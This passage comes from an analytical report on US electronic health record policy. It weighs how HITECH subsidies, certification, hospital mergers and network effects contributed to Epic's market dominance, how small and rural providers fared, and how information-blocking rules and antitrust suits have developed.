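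Batt and Appelbaum make the same argument more forcefully. They describe a "rush to adopt" that favored Epic, Cerner and other established vendors, and contrast it with telecommunications in the 1980s, when the government deliberately wrote rules that favored new entrants. HITECH gave its money to buyers, who spent it on products already on the market.

This fits hospitals in the early years but fits office practices poorly, since many new vendors were still entering that market at the height of the rush. The difference may be because a hospital buying a system for more than $10 million has much more to lose from an untested vendor than a three-doctor practice does.

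Deadlines also cannot explain Epic's later growth. The company nearly doubled its number of hospitals between 2017 and 2023, when hardly any hospital was still buying its first system. If the rush to meet the deadlines had been the main cause of concentration, market shares should have settled once it ended.

HITECH did not scare investors away from health IT start-ups either. Lite (2021) found in a Harvard doctoral dissertation, *Essays on the Economics of Health Care, Productivity, and Market Structure*, that venture capital investors put $2.7 billion into health IT companies before the act, from January 2000 to February 2009, and $6.2 billion after it, from then to August 2018. The share of deals that were seed investments, the earliest kind, rose from 2.9% to 23.8%.

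Lite and his co-authors concluded that HITECH probably did not cause the shift toward seed deals. Seed deals gained about 14 percentage points more in health IT than in the rest of health care, but they grew just as fast in IT companies outside health care and about as fast in European health IT, which HITECH did not subsidize.

The limits of the sample matter more for the question of concentration. The sample includes companies that build tools to use alongside an EHR, and a start-up selling an app to Epic's customers does not threaten Epic. The results suggest that the programs did not discourage health IT start-ups in general, but they don't show whether anyone was willing to fund a new hospital EHR.

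Other critics think the government made certification too easy. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that the early criteria did not test how products performed in real use, so weak systems passed, disappointed their buyers and drove them toward stronger vendors. Many buyers were indeed disappointed. In 2014, HealthTechZone cited a KLAS study in which nearly 40% of EHR users were looking for a replacement.

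This explanation and the one about compliance costs could both be true, since the first edition could have been too easy and the next too expensive for the same small vendors. But they imply opposite remedies. A tougher test in 2011 would have spared some practices a bad purchase, but it would also have meant fewer vendors from the start. The easy test helps explain why customers left weak vendors, but not why so many of them chose Epic.

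### Hospital mergers

When a hospital system buys another hospital or a physician practice, it often moves the new organization onto its own EHR. The vendor of the old software loses a customer without competing for it. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that by 2016 nearly 90% of metropolitan areas had highly concentrated hospital markets, so fewer and larger organizations were choosing software. Epic sells mainly to large organizations, which tend to be the buyers in these deals.

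In the data Lite used, hospital systems bought 78 hospitals in 2008 and 279 in 2013. He scored each hospital's IT from 0 to 7, and the average score rose from 2.9 in 2008 to 5.9 in 2015, or about 0.43 points a year. Newly acquired hospitals gained an extra 0.14 points over the following year, about a third more than the normal pace. The effect came from hospitals with weak IT joining systems with strong IT.

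The motive is explicit in one case from the dissertation. Wetzel County Hospital planned to merge with WVU Health, which used Epic, and its chief executive called the Epic system "the most important piece of the puzzle".

Lite measured what hospitals' software could do, not who made it, so his results do not establish that mergers moved hospitals to Epic. The deals most likely to have caused a switch were those in which a system with strong IT bought a hospital with weak IT. These made up 245 of the 866 deals he could match. If all 245 hospitals had switched to the buyer's vendor, they would represent about 5% of American acute care hospitals. That would be a real effect, but far too small to explain the whole change. However, this estimate covers only the years up to 2014, and other deals could also have led to switches.

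It is also unclear whether mergers are an alternative to the federal explanation. Hospitals with weak IT were more likely to sell, and those with strong IT were more likely to buy. An expensive federal requirement might have persuaded some small hospitals to sell, in which case HITECH contributed to the mergers that then helped Epic. But hospitals had many other reasons to merge, including changes in how insurers paid them, so HITECH does not explain the whole merger wave.

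### Did Epic win on merit?

Epic's defenders can point to its record before HITECH. In 2003 Kaiser Permanente, with 8.4 million patients, chose Epic for a $1.8 billion project. *Comparison of clinical knowledge management capabilities*, a survey of nine vendors from around 2009, lists 160,000 clinical users for Epic, 60,000 for Allscripts and 45,000 for NextGen. Cerner's figure is a surprisingly low 13,000, so the vendors may not all have counted users the same way, but Epic was clearly already a large company before the subsidies.

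Abulibdeh and colleagues want Epic regulated, but their paper also gives the rest of the case that Epic won on merit. Epic built one integrated product while its rivals were assembling theirs from acquisitions. It installs the software with its own staff instead of outside consultants, and it scores well in customer surveys. No law requires a hospital to choose Epic. Leading academic hospitals have chosen it after long evaluations, and many customers have switched to it from its competitors.

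The argument for entrenchment starts with the cost of switching vendors. Abulibdeh and colleagues estimate that moving a large health system off Epic costs hundreds of millions of dollars to more than $1 billion. They add that over 90% of medical students and residents train on Epic, and that its non-compete agreements have made it harder for former staff to help hospitals switch. Epic also benefits from network effects because its customers exchange records most easily with one another.

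Federal officials shared some of these worries about the industry as a whole. In its 2019 proposal, HHS noted that most records are stored in proprietary formats and that vendors rarely disclose export fees in advance. HHS estimated that for each switch, exporting the data alone took a consultant 480 to 4,800 hours and cost about $48,000 to $481,000. Only about 5% of providers changed vendor in a typical year.

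But switching costs protect every incumbent, including Cerner and Meditech, and hospitals left those two anyway, mostly for Epic. Partners HealthCare in Boston budgeted $600 million to move to Epic from software it had largely built itself, and ended up spending $1.2 billion. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite this to illustrate how hard it is to leave Epic, but it actually shows that a buyer will pay an enormous switching cost if it wants the new product enough.

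Evidence from other countries is also ambiguous. Epic installations in Norway, Denmark, Finland and Cambridge, England, went badly. Fewer than 10% of clinicians using the Finnish system agreed that it improved the quality of care. Abulibdeh and colleagues conclude that Epic's success in America reflects the structure of the market more than a better product. But large EHR projects often go badly whoever the vendor is, as they acknowledge, and nobody knows how a competitor would have done in the same hospitals. Epic also won these contracts in countries where HITECH paid no subsidies, so it could evidently persuade large public buyers without them.

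Prices would be better evidence of entrenchment. Epic's revenue grew 48%, from $3.3 billion in 2020 to $4.9 billion in 2023, with estimated operating margins above 30%. But its share of hospitals also grew by about a quarter over those years, so part of the revenue growth came from new customers. The margins could reflect market power, a very good product, or both.

Two antitrust suits against Epic may eventually produce more evidence. Particle Health accuses Epic of cutting off its customers' access to records, and CureIS accuses it of pressuring hospitals to replace CureIS's products with Epic's own. Epic denies both accusations, and both cases were pending when Abulibdeh and colleagues wrote. The suits concern related products, so even a loss for Epic would not establish that it won its hospital customers unfairly.

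On balance, hospitals appear to choose Epic mostly on merit and stay mostly because of entrenchment. Merit probably explained more of Epic's appeal in 2003, when it had few of the advantages of size. A hospital choosing Epic today gets a good product and also a network that no competitor can match. It is hard to say how much of that network advantage Epic would have without the good product.

### How much each cause explains

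No study measures what HITECH did to vendor concentration. A before-and-after comparison suggests the program increased it, since hospital vendor markets became more competitive between 2006 and 2010 and the national concentration index then rose from 2012 onward. But part of the earlier improvement may only reflect new adopters entering the calculation, and mergers and Epic's growth occurred at the same time.

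The method that Dranove and colleagues used would help only partly. Researchers could use it to check whether hospitals with more to gain from the subsidies were more likely to choose Epic, which would be well worth doing. But it would miss the effect of compliance costs, because vendors sell nationally. If certification drove a vendor out of business, no hospital could choose that vendor, including hospitals with little to gain from the subsidies.

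The grades below are therefore judgments, and "hospital concentration" means the share of the largest vendors.

| Cause | Effect on number of vendors | Effect on hospital concentration | Federal responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of each edition | Moderate; good evidence | Probably small | Direct |
| Easy first certification | Large rise, then a partial fall; fairly good evidence | Small | Direct |
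| Subsidies and deadlines | Large rise at first | Moderate until about 2015, small afterward; plausible but untested | Direct |
| Hospital mergers | Small | Moderate; nobody has measured it | Partial at most |
| Epic's product and record | Small | Large; good but indirect evidence | Small |
| Switching costs and network effects | Unclear | Large for keeping customers, smaller for winning them | Partial, since HITECH brought hospitals into these systems sooner |

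Without HITECH, hospitals would probably have bought their systems a couple of years later, and fewer small vendors would have entered and left the market. Epic would most likely still be the market leader, though its lead might be somewhat smaller. The grade for mergers is the most likely to be wrong, but it is also the easiest to check, by matching the list of hospital acquisitions to the vendor each hospital used before and after the sale.

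## Did small practices and small hospitals get usable systems?

Almost every small hospital now has a certified EHR, and so do most doctors' offices. But small and rural providers still lag in the more advanced functions, particularly exchanging data with other organizations.

Small hospitals started out behind. ONC published its latest hospital survey figures in June 2026:

| Hospitals | Fully electronic records, 2010 | Certified EHR, 2018 | Certified EHR, 2024 |
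|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 26.4% | 98.9% | 99.3% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 38.4% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| 400 beds or more | 42.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Critical access hospitals | 24.3% | 98.7% | 99.5% |

The table overstates the rise because the 2010 column uses a stricter test than the later columns. It excludes hospitals that used a mix of computers and paper, which were about half of every group that year. The later columns count hospitals that have a legal agreement with the developer of a certified product, which ONC says is not the same as adopting it.

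Only 51% of hospitals answered the 2024 survey. ONC weighted the answers, but this may not have fully corrected for the missing hospitals. Epic's share of hospitals is 50.8% in the survey but 42.3% in KLAS's count, so the survey may overrepresent the large hospitals that Epic sells to and miss some that are short of money and staff. Still, the missing hospitals would have to be very different from those that answered for the gap to be close to its 2010 size.

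The share of office-based physicians with any EHR rose from 42% in 2008 to 83% in 2014 and 95% in 2024, according to ONC's *Office-based Physician Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026). ONC reports that 91% had a certified EHR in 2024, but CDC's *NEHRS Results and Publications* gives 83.6%. Both agencies used the same national survey, so they probably treated missing or unclear answers differently.

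In 2005, before HITECH, size was the only practice characteristic examined that had a linear relation to the use of electronic records, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *EMR Use by Office-based Physicians*. An early telephone survey by the research firm SK&A found that 30.8% of single-doctor offices had an EHR, compared with 75.5% of the largest offices, according to HealthExec's *Survey*. Small offices later began to catch up. The share of single-doctor offices with an EHR rose from 42.3% in 2013 to 53.7% in 2014, while the share of large offices barely changed, according to Medical Economics' *Solo practices lead EHR adoption growth*.

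### Doctors who stayed out

Almost all hospitals joined the federal program, but many eligible office-based providers did not. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services* reports that 98% of hospitals took part and received $21.8 billion, while 60% of those providers took part and received $16.2 billion.

Many physicians who did not seek the payments still used electronic records. In 2014, 38% of physicians had not applied for the payments and did not plan to, but 47% of that group used a certified EHR, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than 80 percent of ambulatory docs using EHRs*. About 20% of all physicians therefore had no certified EHR and no plans to apply.

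For some physicians, the penalties were probably cheaper than compliance. A physician who received $100,000 a year from Medicare would have lost $1,000 in 2015, $2,000 in 2016 and $3,000 in 2017. Someone about to retire could sensibly accept those losses rather than buy a system and learn to use it. HIT Consultant reported that fewer than one in ten physicians in the 2014 data had no plans to adopt an EHR, and that 41% of those gave retirement as the reason.

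The adoption rate also rises when a solo doctor who uses paper records retires or sells the practice to a hospital, even though no small practice has gained a system. The same happens when a struggling rural hospital closes. Surveys of surviving providers therefore somewhat overstate how well the program served small providers, though it is hard to say by how much.

### Certified systems and advanced functions

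Certification was a poor guide to what a rural hospital could do. In *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records*, Anzalone, Liu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 41,838 annual hospital survey responses from 2008 to 2023. They tracked both certified systems and "comprehensive" ones, which had many functions, including clinical notes, test results, ordering and decision support.

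In 2016, the shares of rural and urban hospitals that had certified systems were within about two percentage points of each other, but rural hospitals were 25 points behind on comprehensive systems. By 2020, 75% of all hospitals had a comprehensive system, but hospitals in the most rural areas were still more than 30 points behind metropolitan ones. The survey then dropped the questions used to calculate this measure, so we can't use it to tell whether the gap has closed.

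Rural hospitals are mostly small, with a median of 43 beds against nearly 230 for urban ones. Anzalone and colleagues found that adoption grew more slowly at rural hospitals even after adjusting for beds, ownership and region, so size does not explain the whole difference.

*Revisiting the rural and urban divide in hospital health information technology adoption* (Yan, Maguire and Chen, 2025) compares hospitals' adoption of individual functions in 2023. Its rural group excludes hospitals in and around small towns, which generally fell between the two groups shown here.

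| Function | Metropolitan hospitals | Rural hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients can view their record online | 99% | 100% |
| Patients can download it | 98% | 97% |
| Patients can send it to another provider | 90% | 78% |
| Patients can open it in other apps | 92% | 78% |
| Hospital can search for records elsewhere | 95% | 85% |
| Outside records are available electronically | 84% | 64% |
| Hospital uses outside records | 90% | 72% |

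Rural hospitals caught up on letting patients view and download their records but not on sending those records, although Stage 2 of meaningful use covered all three. One plausible reason is that a hospital can show patients its own records without much help, while sending them requires working connections to other organizations.

Many of these differences are associated with being small or independent. Rural hospitals had 0.63 fewer of the study's eight patient functions on average, but the difference fell to 0.25 after Yan and colleagues adjusted for bed size, ownership, teaching status and membership of a hospital system.

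*Trending in the right direction* (Apathy, Holmgren and colleagues, 2025) found that critical access hospitals increased their use of advanced functions between 2018 and 2023. Urban hospitals improved too, and the gap between rural and urban hospitals narrowed for eight of the 16 functions that Anzalone and colleagues followed and widened for the other eight. One of the largest remaining gaps is in reporting disease cases to public health authorities directly from the EHR, which 71% of urban hospitals and 46% of rural ones did in 2023. All these studies rely on hospitals' own answers, and most of the questions ask whether a function exists, not whether it works well.

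In doctors' offices, the gap between small and large practices depends on the task. *Computerized Capability of Office-Based Physicians to Identify Patients* reports that in 2017, 53% of solo doctors could use a computer to find patients who were due for preventive or follow-up care, compared with 70% of doctors in two-doctor practices and 70% in practices with six or more. The difference nearly vanished after adjustment for other characteristics, including whether the doctor used an EHR. For this fairly simple task, solo doctors seem to have lagged mainly because more of them had no EHR, rather than because their EHRs were worse.

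Quality reporting was harder. *Primary Care Practices' Ability to Report Electronic Clinical Quality Measures* describes a project with small and medium-sized practices, nearly all of which had certified EHRs. Many could not readily use these systems to produce reliable figures on the quality of their care, although certification was supposed to cover the software needed for meaningful use. The paper calls the near-universal use of certified systems "a major success" and the inability to report quickly "a major failure".

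### Payments, extension centers and web-based products

The payment formula favored small hospitals. Before the adjustment for Medicare share, a hospital with 1,000 discharges a year started from $2,000 per discharge, while one with 10,000 started from about $377. Dranove and colleagues' estimate does not cover the smallest buyers, so it is unclear how much the money mattered to them. By 2013, 89% of critical access hospitals had an EHR, according to ONC's *Critical Access Hospitals Report Challenges, Yet Forge Ahead*. But in a survey of nearly 800 of these hospitals, 60% reported major financial challenges with EHR adoption and 30% technical ones, according to Healthcare Dive.

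Small practices also had problems that money alone could not solve. Many doctors saw little benefit in an EHR and did not want to reorganize their work around one. HITECH therefore created Regional Extension Centers, which gave technical help and advice to small practices, critical access hospitals and other rural providers. These centers were sensible to fund, because a three-doctor practice rarely has anyone on staff who can compare products or set one up. Their effect is hard to measure, because practices that seek help may be keener on EHRs than those that don't, or may be having more trouble. The quality-reporting project suggests that practices needed such help for years after installation.

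Small practices also got some help from the market through web-based EHRs, which run on the vendor's computers, so a practice can avoid buying and maintaining a server. *HITECH Spurs EHR Vendor Competition and Innovation, Resulting in Increased Adoption* reports that web-based products made up 15% to 35% of the EHRs chosen by new adopters in small practices in 2011, compared with 3% to 4% in large practices. In 2008, the range for small practices was 6% to 12%.

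The ranges are wide because Joseph and colleagues could not classify the products that 42% to 49% of new users chose each year. The low figure apparently counts all the unclassified products as traditional software, and the high figure leaves them out. If so, the study classified the products of only about 43% of new small-practice users in 2011 (15.0 divided by 34.5 is 0.43). The true share could even be above 35% if most of the unclassified products were web-based. Small practices probably did prefer web-based products, since their low figure is several times the high figure for large practices, but the exact numbers don't deserve much weight.

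SK&A's marketing director credited the growth among small practices to the more than 450 products available. This counts in favor of the crowded market of those years, even though most of its vendors were tiny, since a practice with a small budget and an unusual specialty had a decent chance of finding a product that suited it.

### Dependence on the vendor

Choosing a cheap product from a small vendor could leave a practice poorly connected. Everson, Barker and Patel, three researchers at ONC, examined this in a 2022 paper in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, using a survey of physicians from 2019. Healthcare IT News' *A fragmented EHR market is fueling interoperability divide, says ONC study* gives their main figures:

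| Practice size | Can send, receive or search for outside data | Can integrate it into the EHR |
|---|---|---|
| One physician | 44% | 17% |
| 4 to 10 physicians | 71% | 30% |
| More than 50 physicians | 76% | 51% |

The choice of EHR developer explained much more of the difference between small and large practices than participation in the federal incentive program, which explained little. Five developers supplied 42% of physicians, the next five supplied 21%, and 27% used other vendors. The researchers suggested that small practices might be unable to afford better-connected products, find it hard to compare them, or care more about other features.

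*Health interoperability across phenotypes of family physician practices* notes that a practice's ownership, size and EHR are so closely related that it may not be realistic to separate their effects. A large practice has a better-connected vendor, but it also has staff who can set up the connections, so the study cannot establish that a solo doctor who bought the same software would exchange data as well as a large practice.

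Doctors who bought from big vendors could also have trouble with data from outside. *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians* compares how often users of different products had "ideal" experiences with outside medication data. If half of athenahealth's users did, the study's odds ratios would imply about 62% for Epic, 27% for eClinicalWorks and 19% for Allscripts. eClinicalWorks and Allscripts were among the five market leaders in the 2022 paper. The choice of vendor made no clear difference for notes from independent practices, perhaps because the trouble lay with the practices sending them.

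A small provider also had to worry about whether its vendor would survive. In 2010, Healthland, McKesson, Siemens and GE together supplied 22% of hospitals, according to ONC's survey. By 2024 each vendor's share had fallen to zero. Of the four, Healthland mattered most to small hospitals. It supplied 4.8% of hospitals, or roughly 200, in 2012, and the company now called TruBridge bought it in 2015.

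A hospital could sometimes keep its software for a while when another company bought its vendor. When Cerner took over Siemens's customers, its share rose by about as much as Siemens's fell, so at first many hospitals were using the same product under a new owner. But the new owner could later stop developing it. TruBridge and Healthland together had 13.9% of hospitals in 2010, and TruBridge had 7.1% in 2024. Many of their customers went elsewhere, and each would have had to pay for a new system, retrain its staff and move its data. Even the low end of HHS's estimate of the cost of exporting the data is a lot of money for a hospital with 25 beds.

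A small hospital can avoid some of this by renting access to a larger hospital's EHR system or by joining the larger organization. Healthcare Dive reports that critical access hospitals that belonged to larger hospital systems or pooled their purchasing were much more likely to have advanced technology. The Flex Monitoring Team's *EHR Capabilities and Interoperability in Critical Access Hospitals* finds that system affiliation helps explain differences in how well these hospitals share information. Neither comparison proves that affiliation caused the differences, since large systems may prefer to buy hospitals that are already in good shape.

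A small hospital that rents its EHR from a larger one loses some independence. The larger hospital decides how to configure the software and when to upgrade it, and may compete with the smaller one for patients. If their relationship breaks down, the small hospital needs a new EHR as well as a new partner. For many small hospitals, renting is probably still better than running an aging system with two IT staff.

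### Small users and small suppliers

When a small hospital drops TruBridge and rents Epic from a larger neighbor, it may well get better software, but a small vendor loses a customer and the market becomes more concentrated. People who complain that regulation hurts "the little guy" often don't say whether they mean small users or small suppliers, though a rule can burden the two differently and helping one may not help the other.

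| Policy or arrangement | Small provider | Small vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive payments | Covered part of the cost | Brought in customers, who could also choose a large vendor |
| Certification | Gave some assurance about the product and access to payments | Imposed a fixed cost with each edition |
| Hardship exemptions for providers | Avoided a penalty | Weakened customers' reason to buy |
| Regional Extension Centers | Gave advice and technical help | Depended on which products practices chose |
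| Renting a larger hospital's EHR | Often gained functions, lost some control | Lost a customer |

AI rules raise the same problem, because a "small AI business" could be a company that trains a model or one that buys access to it.

Exempting small vendors from certification would have saved them the cost of each new edition, but their customers would still have needed a certified product. Unless the government had also changed the rules for those doctors, they would have had good reason to switch to a certified vendor.

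## Did the mandates make records move between vendors?

The mandates only partly succeeded in making records move between vendors. Doctors and hospitals exchange far more electronic data than they did in 2009, but exchange still works much better between two customers of the same vendor. In 2022, 38% of primary care physicians found it very easy to use information from outside organizations with the same vendor's EHR, but only 8% did when the vendor was different. *Costs of Technological Frictions* (Dix, Moran and Nguyen, 2024) cites these survey figures and estimates that, for hospitals, exchange within vendors had been improving while exchange between vendors stagnated.

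Because records move poorly between vendors, a hospital whose neighbors all use Epic has a reason to choose Epic regardless of how well the software works internally. Weak exchange between vendors is therefore both a failure of the federal program and a possible cause of market concentration.

### Adoption before exchange

Starting with adoption was reasonable, since a doctor can't send electronic data to an office that keeps paper charts. But the government asked for very little data exchange until most hospitals had chosen their software.

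| Stage of meaningful use | Main requirements for exchange between providers |
|---|---|
| Stage 1, from 2011 | One test of the ability to send clinical data |
| Stage 2, from 2014 | A care summary for more than 50% of referrals and transfers, with more than 10% going electronically, plus one exchange with another vendor's system or a test |
| Stage 3, 2015 rule | An electronic summary for more than 50% of referrals and transfers, and outside summaries added to the record for more than 40% of new patients |

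For Stage 2, officials first proposed that the 10% go to unaffiliated recipients who used a different vendor. The final rule required only one such exchange, or a test with a system the government had designated. A hospital with 10,000 referrals and transfers a year could pass by sending about 1,000 summaries to clinics with the same vendor and one to a clinic with a different vendor. Stage 3 required much more, but Medicare later replaced its thresholds with a points system.

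Most independent hospitals had already signed contracts by 2011, when the payment rules gave almost no weight to the ability to exchange data with other vendors' customers. A much stricter test in 2011 might well have failed, because few providers had anyone to exchange data with. By 2014, that was a much weaker reason for a lenient test.

Providers also had little reason to do more than the mandates required. A hospital that sends complete records promptly mostly helps the next provider, who may be a competitor, and makes it easier for the patient to leave.

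### Why a valid message may be hard to use

Stage 2 required certified products to produce care summaries in a standard document format. A summary passes the format's tests if it has the right sections and puts acceptable codes in the right places. Passing is weak evidence that the recipient's software can use the summary.

Suppose a hospital discharges a patient on 25 mg of metoprolol, a heart drug, twice a day, and sends a valid summary to a clinic whose record lists 50 mg of Lopressor. The clinic's software has to match the summary to the right patient and recognize that Lopressor is a brand of metoprolol. Someone then has to work out which dose is current. If the software can't match the patient and the drug, it stores the summary as an attachment. The doctor can read the attachment if there is time, but the software won't use it when checking a new prescription for interactions.

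When the sender and recipient use the same vendor, that vendor can avoid much of this trouble because it designed the data structure at both ends. Two different vendors have to agree on every detail the standard leaves open, and keep agreeing as each updates its product.

Survey results fit this account. In 2019, only 36% of physicians had outside information available electronically when they saw a patient, and 70% of hospitals reported more difficulty exchanging data with users of other vendors' systems. Dix and colleagues quote President Obama as saying that "everyone has different systems, they don't all talk to each other". But even with the same vendor, only 38% of primary care physicians found exchange very easy. Hospitals customize their systems heavily, so two Epic customers don't have identical software.

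### How poor exchange favors the largest vendor

The network effect works through the difference between the two kinds of exchange. Let N be the number of patients a hospital shares with other providers in a year, and let g be how much more each same-vendor exchange is worth to it than an exchange between vendors. If a share *a* of those patients come from or go to users of vendor A, and a share *b* come from or go to users of vendor B, then choosing A over B is worth an extra

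N × g × (a − b)

each year, on top of any difference in price or quality. For illustration, take a hospital that shares 20,000 patients, 60% of them with A's customers and 20% with B's, and set g at $50.

| Situation (illustrative) | A's extra value per year |
|---|---|
| Starting point | $400,000 |
| A neighbor with 10% of the patients moves from B to A | $600,000 |
| Exchange between vendors improves, so g falls to $25 | $200,000 |
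| Only same-vendor exchange improves, so g rises to $80 | $640,000 |

The effect reinforces itself because, as the second row shows, each hospital that joins A gives the remaining ones more reason to follow. The last row shows a less obvious effect, which is that an improvement all of A's customers welcome can make it harder for B to compete, even if no one at A intends to harm B.

This advantage depends on a vendor's share among a hospital's own partners, so a vendor that is small nationally can have it in a town where everyone uses that vendor. That helps explain how regional vendors survived for years, but the same effect works against them once the biggest local hospital switches.

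These sums are small compared with the cost of a hospital EHR, and on their own they would change a hospital's choice of vendor only when the options were otherwise close. But the hospital may also gain or lose patients because of its choice, which would matter much more to it financially.

### What happens when hospitals come to share a vendor

Dix and colleagues measured the effects on patients and on where patients go. They combined two national surveys of hospitals' software with Medicare claims from 2005 to 2019, and looked at pairs of hospitals in which one switched to the other's vendor. They compared the change in those pairs' shared patients with the change at pairs whose vendors had not come to match.

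For patients transferred directly from one hospital to the other, charges fell by 3.7% and scans such as X-rays by 2.1%. For patients referred from one to the other, tests fell by 2.8% and hospital admissions within 60 days by 11.3%. For example, if 20 in every 100 referred patients would otherwise have been admitted, about 18 were. The effects were largest for high-risk patients and for those going to lower-quality hospitals.

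The pairs also shared 8% more transfers and 9% to 10% more referrals. The increase was largest when hospitals switched to Epic. Hospitals did not transfer or refer more patients overall, so the extra patients would otherwise have gone to other hospitals. Over the 15 years, vendor changes redirected almost 100,000 Medicare transfers and 15 million referrals, worth $7.3 billion in Medicare spending. That is roughly half a billion dollars a year, a modest sum for Medicare but a strong incentive for the hospitals involved. At the average rate, a hospital that receives 500 transfers a year from local Epic customers would gain about 40 more by switching to Epic, minus any it lost from users of its old system.

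Dix and colleagues give good evidence that the shared vendor explains the extra patients, even though hospitals may choose a neighbor's vendor because they already plan to work together more closely. Their results held when they excluded hospitals that changed owners. They also found no increase after vendor changes that left a pair with different software, so the disruption of switching isn't the explanation. In their most useful test, they predicted each hospital's vendor from the vendors used by its parent organization's hospitals in other markets, which should have little to do with local partnerships, and the effects became larger.

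Another difference-in-differences study found that patient sharing rose by between 4.1% and 19.3% under a common vendor, a range that includes both of these estimates. The evidence that vendor choice affects where patients go is therefore fairly solid, at least for the years before 2020. There is less evidence that sharing a vendor improves patients' health. Medicare patients are also mostly old, and they may gain more from a complete record than a healthy 30-year-old would.

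A doctor who sends a patient to the hospital that is easiest to exchange records with may pass over a better one. Dix and colleagues found that when a hospital switched to a vendor used by better hospitals in its area, outcomes improved for the patients it sent to them, but outcomes got worse when the new vendor's other local users were worse hospitals.

### Would one vendor be better?

Other studies find more record exchange where vendor markets are more concentrated. This correlation is hard to interpret because an area dominated by one big hospital system tends to have both a concentrated vendor market and a lot of exchange within that system. But it fits the idea that records move more easily between users of the same vendor, which Dix and colleagues take to its logical conclusion.

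Researchers modeled how hospitals weigh distance, cost, quality and ease of record exchange when they transfer patients. They estimated that perfect exchange everywhere would raise the joint welfare of hospitals and transferred patients by 21%, as much as shortening the trip by 57 kilometers. Perfecting exchange only between hospitals that share a vendor would achieve 34% of that gain, partly because more patients would go to the wrong hospital. Moving every hospital to Epic, with exchange at the best level seen in the data, would achieve 61%.

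A regulator who cared only about exchanging records would therefore have a respectable case for an Epic monopoly. Dix and colleagues don't endorse one, and they point out that their model leaves out how a monopoly might affect prices. The model also can't separate the benefits to patients from the benefits to the staff who send them, so some of the 21% may reflect the value of less paperwork rather than better care.

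Policymakers face a dilemma because concentration can improve record exchange, while poor exchange between vendors encourages concentration. If they do nothing, hospitals will keep moving to Epic to solve the exchange problem for themselves, and each move will look sensible to the hospital making it. Of the major vendors, Epic has the best exchange among its own customers and therefore the biggest gap between internal and external exchange, and it has the least to gain commercially if that gap closes.

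Dix and colleagues suggest enforcing minimum standards for exchange between vendors, which could provide some of the gain without a monopoly. Congress had already adopted a version of this approach in 2016.

### The ban on information blocking

The 21st Century Cures Act prohibits information blocking, which is unreasonable interference with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. Exchange networks and developers of certified software face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Providers don't face fines, but since 2024 they can lose part of their Medicare payments.

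Unusually, the law makes a company justify a refusal to share. ONC wrote a list of exceptions for practices that, for example, protect privacy or security or avoid harm to a patient. A practice outside the exceptions isn't automatically illegal, so investigators have to look at each case.

Congress paired the ban with technical requirements. ONC's 2020 rule required certified products to offer a standard interface through which another program can request specific items, such as a patient's medications, and receive them as structured data. This is much more useful than a long document, but the rule doesn't require the receiving software to be able to interpret the data.

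The government also set up a national exchange framework, the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA). Networks that volunteer to join agree to common rules, so that a hospital connected to one can request records from members of the others. *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts* (Olsen, 2026) reports that ONC awarded a new contract in June 2026 for overseeing compliance with those rules, as the number of records exchanged reached about a billion.

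Congress banned information blocking in 2016, but the rules didn't apply until April 2021, and the inspector general of HHS couldn't impose fines until September 2023. Between 2016 and 2023, the number of hospitals using Epic more than doubled by the federal count.

Two years after fines became available, the inspector general had announced none for information blocking, and HHS was promising tougher enforcement. By September 2026, Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability* included a story that developers could lose their certification if ONC found them blocking information. That would be a far harsher penalty than a fine, because the vendor's customers need certified software. But the threat is credible mainly against small vendors, because decertifying Epic would leave more than 40% of American hospitals without a certified system. A single $1 million fine is about 0.02% of Epic's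 2023 revenue.

ONC received 1,792 claims of possible information blocking between April 2021 and spring 2026, about one a day, according to its *Information Blocking Claims* (2026). ONC stresses that logging a claim doesn't mean anyone has investigated it. Of the claims, 1,407 were against providers and 293 were against developers of certified software. Patients made 1,096 of the claims.

These claims can't establish whether hospitals do most of the blocking. A patient who can't get a record knows which hospital refused but can't tell whether its software vendor was responsible. Providers and exchange networks see vendors' conduct much more closely, but providers made only 216 claims and networks seven. Some may be happy with their vendors, while others may hesitate to report a supplier they would struggle to replace.

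Fewer exchange networks now report information blocking in ONC's survey, but some companies may be doing it frequently, according to Olsen (2026), in *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*. The decline is encouraging, though it matters little if the companies that still block data hold most of the records.

### The deferred changes of October 2026

In December 2025, HHS proposed to narrow some of the exceptions. AHIMA, an association of health records professionals, called the changes minor, while the law firm McDermott described them as a tightening. Two of the exceptions concern how a company supplies data. One allows a company to refuse a request in some circumstances if it has already offered other ways of getting the data. The other allows a company in TEFCA to insist on using TEFCA with another participant.

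These exceptions matter most to start-ups that want a custom connection to a large vendor's system, because they give the vendor a lawful reason to offer only its standard connections. Narrowing them would probably help new competitors, but it could burden small EHR vendors, who would have to answer the same custom requests with far fewer programmers.

The government issued the final HTI-5 rule on October 26, 2026. The rule cuts certification criteria but delays decisions on information blocking (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Most of it takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, and the existing information-blocking exceptions stay in place for now. Vendors therefore get relief from certification costs before start-ups get any clearer right to connect to vendors' systems.

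### The cases against Epic

Three lawsuits accuse Epic of using its control of records to shut out competitors. Epic denies all of the allegations.

Particle Health, a start-up that gathers medical records for its clients, sued Epic in federal court in New York in September 2024, alleging that it used its share of the EHR market to crush competition in tools for health insurers. In September 2025 the judge dismissed five of the nine claims, including conspiracy and defamation, but let three federal antitrust claims and one claim of interference with a contract proceed, Healthcare Dive reported. Epic calls the suit baseless and says Particle obtained confidential records under false pretenses, which Particle denies. The exchange network Carequality had imposed a corrective plan on Particle, and Epic emphasized in a statement to Becker's Hospital Review that the judge considered the plan "entirely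 reasonable".

The case may depend on how the court defines the market. The judge initially limited discovery to questions such as who counts as an insurer and what the two companies' products do, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Particle Health's antitrust lawsuit against Epic moves forward*. If software for insurers isn't a separate market from EHRs, the remaining antitrust claims could fail, whatever Epic did to Particle's customers.

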